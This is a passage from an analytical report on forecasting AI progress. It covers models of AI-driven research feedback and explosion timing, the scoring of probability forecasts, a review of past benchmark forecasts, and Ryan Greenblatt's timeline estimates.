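Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a rate $g_\nu$ of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold a year. The number of researchers grows at a rate $g_R$ of 0.86. The efficiency ratio $r_E$ is therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The capability ratio uses the growth of METR's time horizon, $g_h$, which is 1.93 a year. Software accounts for a share *s* of that growth, estimated at 46%. The constant *k* converts longer time horizons into a larger share of research work automated. Its value, 1.31, comes from the lengths of 96 METR tasks and means that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work humans still do. The parameter $\sigma$, which is 0.61, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Together these give a capability ratio of 3.45.

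All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges that span the published evidence. The efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, the capability ratio in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the data are noisy and describe past rather than current AI development.

It is even less suitable as an estimate of the chance of strong feedback next year. The conditions describe what eventually happens to growth, without specifying when. They also include very mild accelerations. At Tadepalli's central estimate, doubling cumulative research would in the long run raise the growth rate by only about 5%. Such an acceleration would sustain itself without making any single year look unusual.

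The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. A self-sustaining acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

Published estimates of this rate vary widely. Falling prices for models that anyone can download imply a 3.2-fold gain a year at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better hardware. Older data on language models and image recognition imply gains of about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year, respectively. But a study that retrained historical models found that most of the gains appeared only at large scale, and the part that did not depend on scale grew by 9% a year.

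The model also omits limits on computing power for experiments, which could slow an acceleration considerably, so the 49% could be too high. It could also be too low, because the model counts an AI with better research taste than any human only as more efficient at that task. This leaves out the main source of very fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

### When improvements arrive faster and faster at random

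Progress in Tadepalli's model is smooth once the parameters are fixed, but in Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random, at a rate proportional to $A^{\beta(r-1)}$. Capability still becomes infinite only if *r* is above 1, whatever the size of the improvements, and chance affects only when this happens.

In earlier results from this model, larger steps delayed the explosion on average but made one within twelve months more likely. The full distributions show how much the timing varies. In each row of the table below, AI does all the research, *r* is 1.39, and progress starts at the same average pace. All times are in months.

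| Size of each improvement | 90% range of time to explosion | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time until detection | Average time left after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold increase) | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

With 1% improvements, the random delays almost cancel out, so the explosion comes at about the same time in every simulated history. It might come within seven months or take nearly five years if the improvements are tenfold.

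The detection columns describe an idealised observer who has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant or a rising rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. For small steps, the number of improvements needed is approximately

$$n\approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3},\qquad \ell=\beta(r-1)\ln(1+h)$$

where *h* is the size of each improvement (0.1 for 10%), and $\ell$ is the amount each one adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. If $\ell$ is eight times as large, the observer needs only a quarter as many improvements. The evidence builds up quickly, roughly with the cube of *n*, because each later improvement comes from a rate further from the starting one.

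But large improvements also take longer to arrive. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but by then software is improving about ten times as fast as at the start, and less than two months remain on average. With 1% improvements, the observer would still have about ten months.

Real observers would do worse than the formula implies, because it assumes that they see every improvement and know both the original rate and exactly how fast it would rise if it were rising. Li and colleagues suggest that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this.

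In the model, the expected time left shrinks as the explosion approaches, but the uncertainty stays just as large relative to that time. With steps that double capability, a response that takes twelve months has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The table starts at one doubling every 4.5 months, which is already too late to have that chance. The developer whose security upgrade takes eighteen months would have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 8.4 months.

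These results treat *r* as known. Uncertainty about *r* creates a heavy tail of long waits, because an *r* only slightly above 1 makes acceleration very slow. For a range of 0.73 to 2.09, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that *r* exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for an explosion is 17 months, but the chance of waiting more than ten years is 7%. When *t* is large, the chance of waiting more than *t* months is about 8.7/*t*, which falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain if *r* exceeds 1.

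The same uncertainty makes an early explosion more likely. On those assumptions, *r* has a 25% chance of exceeding 1.54, and values that high lead to an explosion within twelve months even if improvements are tiny and arrive smoothly. With *r* fixed at 1.39, the same smooth progress would take nearly 17 months to reach an explosion. An estimate of the tail therefore needs to allow for uncertainty about *r* as well as for large steps.

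Li and colleagues prove that if AI researchers always benefit from an improvement only after some fixed delay, however short, capability never becomes infinite. Progress can still be extremely fast: with a three-month delay and *r* at 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a capability that had improved tenfold would have improved a hundredfold about half a year later, and ten-thousandfold about half a year after that.

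Li and colleagues warn that none of these dates is a forecast. The model leaves out limits on computing power and training data. The calculations are more useful for showing how much a forecast depends on assumptions that can't be tested against past scores.

### How strong the feedback is now

Companies' own figures show that AI does a growing amount of research work, but not how much this speeds up progress. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday in its research organisation. Li and colleagues point out that agents could spend this time on work of little value, and that the figure isn't an estimate of *r*. OpenAI also had more computing power than before, which makes it hard to tell how much the agents contributed, and humans still had to steer the work.

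Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each. These ratings are close to the capability measure in Tadepalli's model. But Anthropic published only overall shares, so outside researchers can't combine the ratings with their own estimates of which tasks are bottlenecks.

The strongest sign of feedback is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the speedup may have come from more staff and computing power rather than from AI's help. The estimate also covers only one company and the kind of work on which AI improves most easily. Still, it makes strong feedback next year a realistic possibility.

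The ECI gives less support. The 13 record-setting reasoning models up to September 2026 stayed close to a straight line, and Claude Fable 5.2 is the only later model well above it. But a nearly straight line doesn't rule out moderate feedback. If there are six records a year and software doubles every 4.5 months, each record represents an improvement of about 36%, and the detection formula requires about 13 records, even for an observer who knows the original rate. Thirteen records would barely be enough if AI had been speeding up research since the first reasoning model, and too few if the speedup began later.

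About 15% seems a reasonable value for *p*, the probability of strong feedback in the next twelve months. Strong feedback means that AI at least doubles the pace of publicly scored progress for most of the year, or raises it even more for a shorter time. METR's finding is a reason not to go much lower. But AI still needs human direction, and faster research inside a company takes time to lead to a released model, so *p* probably shouldn't be much higher either.

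For the conditional chance *q*, a pace of 28 points a year from the first day, with a standard deviation of 8, gives a 40% chance of gaining at least 30. A pace that triples or quadruples on a random day gives 43% or 62%. A value of about 50% is a fair compromise. With the baseline of 6%, the total is

$$0.85\times 6\%+0.15\times 50\%=12.6\%$$

or about 13%. If *p* is 5%, the total is 8%, and if *p* is 30%, it is 19%.

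This works only if the baseline excludes strong feedback. A prediction-market price, for example, can't serve as the baseline, because traders have already allowed for the possibility that AI speeds up research. Claude Fable 5.2's high score also shouldn't raise both *p* and the baseline's trend or volatility. The recent trend probably already includes some help from AI, so *p* should cover only a further increase in that help.

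## Testing a stated probability

If the ECI gains less than 30 points next year, that will be only weak evidence about whether 13% was a good estimate. A forecaster who ignored AI's contribution to research and estimated 6% would have assigned this outcome a probability of 94% instead of 87%, so it would favour the lower estimate by only 1.08 to 1.

If two other forecasters put the chance of a fast year at 2% and 8%, a year without one favours the 2% forecast by 0.98 to 0.92, or 1.07 to 1. If years are independent, these ratios multiply, and it takes about 47 slow years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. Even if 2% is exactly right, a run that long has only a 39% chance. A single fast year favours the 8% forecast by 4 to 1, which cancels the evidence of 22 slow ones. Allowing for such reversals, the odds would typically take almost 90 years to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the correct forecast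 if 2% is right, and almost 60 if 8% is right.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a wider gap, with experts giving a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 and superforecasters giving 8%. If no such acceleration occurs, the outcome will favour the superforecasters over the experts by only 1.15 to 1.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a fast year arrives, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.998 and someone who gave it 2% scores 0.960, although the second probability was 20 times as high. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them better, at 6.9 and 3.9. Someone who said 0% gets a perfect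 score under either rule every year until the first fast one, when their Brier score is 1 and their logarithmic score is infinite.

### Getting more evidence from each year

Forecasters can be tested much sooner if they publish a whole distribution for the year's gain. Suppose both expect 14 points and use a normal curve. A 2% chance of gaining at least 30 points then implies a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and an 8% chance implies 11.4. Each year we can compare how much probability the two curves put near the actual gain. A gain of exactly 14 favours the narrower curve by 1.46 to 1. A gain of 25 favours the wider one by 1.16 to 1, even though it is below the 30 points that define a fast year. The odds in favour of the correct curve would typically reach 20 to 1 in about 26 years if the narrower one is right and 16 years if the wider one is.

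This mostly tests the middle of the curve, though. If the second forecaster instead used the narrow curve and added a separate scenario in which AI speeds up its own research, the two forecasters would agree about ordinary years, so ordinary gains would provide almost no evidence about who was right. Forecasters have to check the probability of that scenario against other evidence, such as measurements of how much AI helps researchers.

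Measuring gains over shorter windows also shortens the test. If shocks are independent, half-yearly gains cut the 26 years to 13, and quarterly gains to less than 7. But errors in the two scores add about 8 to the variance of a measured gain, whether the window is a year or a quarter. On the narrower curve, real progress over a quarter has a variance of only 15, so error would make up about a third of the total. One major release can also account for a whole quarter's gain and be followed by a quarter with none.

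Forecasting several measures at once gives more evidence only to the extent that they move independently. Ten measures that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other provide roughly as much evidence about the overall pace as two independent ones. If all ten had a fast year together, someone who treated them as independent would multiply ten odds of 4 to 1 and get about a million to 1 from what may be a single event. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that scores on the five benchmarks it covers are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability.

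### Past forecasts and their results

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Published forecasts support this only in part. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran an early forecasting contest that included the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI's review covers 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Two relevant rounds are reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own forecasts from *AI 2027*.

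| What people forecast | When | Forecast | Result | Main cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 2021 | about 13% | about 50% | Trend |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Trend, near a ceiling |
| The same by the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Trend, near a ceiling |
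| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, by the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Trend |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | around the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Question and trend |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems, in 2026 (FRI experts) | November–December 2025 | 14% | at least 33% | Question and trend |
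| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (FRI experts) | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Trend |

These forecasts are medians, so the results can't show whether anyone's spread was too narrow. Testing that requires intervals. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for five independent questions, on average one result should fall outside its interval, and three or more should fall outside only 6% of the time. Three misses would be a good reason to widen the intervals.

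A result almost four times the median forecast, as on MATH, suggests that forecasters assumed too slow a trend. Scores that follow an S-shaped curve rise slowly at first and then quickly, so someone who extends recent gains in percentage points will expect too little progress. FRI reports that in a separate study, both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and two other benchmarks.

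It is easy to make the opposite mistake near the top of the curve. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to approach the maximum quickly because the scores had reached the steep part of the curve. But the models Epoch AI has run on it have together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve more than all of them combined. On Cybench, by contrast, some respondents ignored the existing trend and argued from how hard the benchmark seemed. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% reached), and on RE-Bench (1.1 forecast, 1.13 reached).

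The revenue question gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion. Measured in ratios, the outdated figure explains nearly half of their error, and faster growth than they expected explains the rest.

The same survey included a few yes-or-no questions, which can be graded with a Brier score. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, even though the respondents forecast benchmark scores well. Three questions are too few to show much about how well they estimate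 probabilities.

The LiveCodeBench forecast looks like the worst of the recent ones, but luck may explain part of the error because, as a reader pointed out, the set had just 15 problems. FRI's experts did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed by solving five problems. When the survey ran, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and if ten such models tried independently, at least one would do so 39% of the time. The forecast was for the highest score, so luck could only push the result up. Progress was probably faster than the experts expected, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

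There is no such excuse for the time-horizon forecast. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when FRI opened its survey on 20 April, so the median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to the average doubling time since 2019, but METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are far shorter. Eighteen days into the survey, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to 8 hours in less than six months.

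*AI 2027* mostly erred in the other direction. Its forecasters found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, averaged over categories of prediction. The median over the 15 separate predictions is 84%, but seven of those concern computing power, which the AI Futures Project considers less informative. On the 80% time horizon, actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up research was also too high from the start. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained that when they made it, METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down had not yet come out. Only the SWE-bench miss is clearly an error about the trend. Because a scenario is a single path, grading it can't show whether the forecasters gave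 the right probability to faster or slower ones.

By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had shortened their timelines again because of fast progress in coding. Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

The recent underestimates of progress are probably not independent. Those for LiveCodeBench and the 80% time horizon, and Cotra's at the start of this report, all concern programming and date from the months when coding models improved unusually fast, so they may amount to one surprise rather than three. Cotra had placed third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey one year but still underestimated progress the next.

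Underestimates of AI progress also come to light sooner than overestimates. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten predictions about the end of the year and counted one as already falsified, the prediction that AI would not be able to play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. One Claude model had finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and another had finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. A prediction that AI won't do something by December can be proved wrong in May but can't be proved right until December. Anyone who scores such predictions midyear will therefore find too many cases of surprisingly fast progress.

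Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show whose long-run view is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real work.

### Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publishes the trends behind his probabilities, so others can check both. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. This required the time horizon to double nine times, or every 96 days on average. He expected it to double every 170 days, which left time for only five doublings. That pace was faster than the long-run average, but slower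 than the 135 days of 2025 because the data were consistent with a one-time boost from OpenAI's o3 model.

Most of the 25% must reflect doubt about the trend itself, because ordinary yearly fluctuations can't account for it. In a random walk that gains five doublings on average over that period, a 25% chance of nine would require a yearly volatility of nearly four doublings, but the historical paces he cited differ by only about one doubling a year. Greenblatt put 10% to 15% on time horizons growing so much faster than exponentially that doublings would take half as long as he expected. Kokotajlo put 35% on the same possibility, which was one of their main disagreements.

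Greenblatt also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, from 25% to 15%. He thought that even after AI could reliably do month-long benchmark tasks, it would probably need about two more years to replace research engineers, and then another 3 to 18 months to take over the rest of the research.

A few months later, Greenblatt examined Anthropic's expectation that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic describes this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he restated the expectation in checkable terms, such as whether AI can do virtually all AI research without human help, and gave it a probability of about 6%.

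His main reason was the trend. Extending METR's results to the end of 2026 gave a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 hours at 80%. For Anthropic to be right, AI would have to replace research engineers completely by about then. Help from AI wouldn't speed up progress enough to get there in time, because even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. The remaining possibility was a breakthrough, but he estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in automated software engineering happen about once a decade, rather than every couple of years.

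At a rate of one per decade, the chance of at least one in the next year and a half is about 14%. If a little under half of those came early enough and were large enough, the probability would be 6%. Greenblatt doesn't present the figure as the result of a calculation, and says it partly reflects the views of people with shorter timelines.

He also said in advance how he would update his forecast, which made a prediction about 2027 partly testable in 2026. If by June 2026 AI made research engineers about three times as productive and usually completed tasks of several weeks inside AI companies, he would raise the 6% to about 15%. That would multiply the odds by about 2.8, a far larger change than a year without powerful AI could justify. If engineers were instead 1.75 times as productive by the end of 2026, as he expected, he would move his forecast slightly later.

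Progress on METR's tasks was faster than Greenblatt expected. In May, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes passed the level he had extrapolated for December. If month-long tasks were nine doublings away in August 2025, and a working month is 167 hours, AI had completed more than three of those doublings in less than nine months, or about one every 80 days. The remaining 5.8 doublings needed a pace of one every 105 days. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts the recent pace at about four months per doubling, which is a little too slow. The event now required only a modest speed-up, whereas it had originally required progress almost twice as fast as Greenblatt expected.

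Part of this gain may have been temporary. According to Wiblin, Mythos brought six months of progress in three on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and the pace returned to normal over the next two months. He thinks Anthropic trained an unusually large model earlier than the trend implied. Progress would jump each time a company did this, but the pace between jumps wouldn't change. He admits that two data points aren't enough to settle this. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their old pace makes a lasting change more plausible.

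Before the Mythos result, Greenblatt had already raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). His estimate depends on the definition. He gives 30% to AI contributing more to the research than all the humans combined, and perhaps 26% to AI doing so well that removing the humans would slow the work by only about 5%.

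Several coding models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. He had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected faster progress. He had also underestimated how much the kind of task matters. On programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he had expected a 50% time horizon about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimated about 20 times. An AI can write tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. He still saw poor judgement as a serious obstacle, since on research projects AI often made bad choices or treated weak results as good.

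Early in 2025 he gave too much weight to very fast progress, and after GPT-5 he gave it too little. The second error looks more like a mistake about the trend, because he slowed his forecast after a disappointing summer and the doubling time then stayed short. Volatility alone could still explain two errors in opposite directions.

It is harder to say whether June 2026 met Greenblatt's condition for raising the 6%, because he had set a clear threshold in advance but there was no agreed way to measure it. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them about four times as productive at coding. It also cites a METR study that found gains of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. These figures cover different work and rely on different methods. Greenblatt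 wrote the same month that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

### A checklist for anyone's figure

Someone who reads a probability of fast AI progress can ask eight things about it. The last column gives the answers for Greenblatt's 25%.

| Item | What to ask | Greenblatt's 25% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen, by what date, and who decides? | 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, with no named judge |
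| Measure | Can the measure register the event if it happens? | Doubtful: he warned that METR's tasks might not work beyond about 8 hours |
| Data window | Which years set the trend? | A pace between the long-run average and that of 2025 |
| Breaks | Does the forecaster treat a recent change of pace as lasting, and count it only once? | He thought the 2025 speed-up might be a one-time boost |
| Model | What shape does progress take? | Roughly exponential, with 10% to 15% on much faster growth |
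| Tail | Where does the chance of an extreme result come from? | Mostly from doubt about the trend, including a possible breakthrough |
| Feedback | When does AI start to speed up AI research, and by how much? | Substantially only at around month-long tasks |
| Sensitivity | How far does the answer move when each input changes? | With doublings every 170 days, the 80% horizon reaches about 11 hours by 2028; every 120 days, about 48 hours; every 96 days, a working month |
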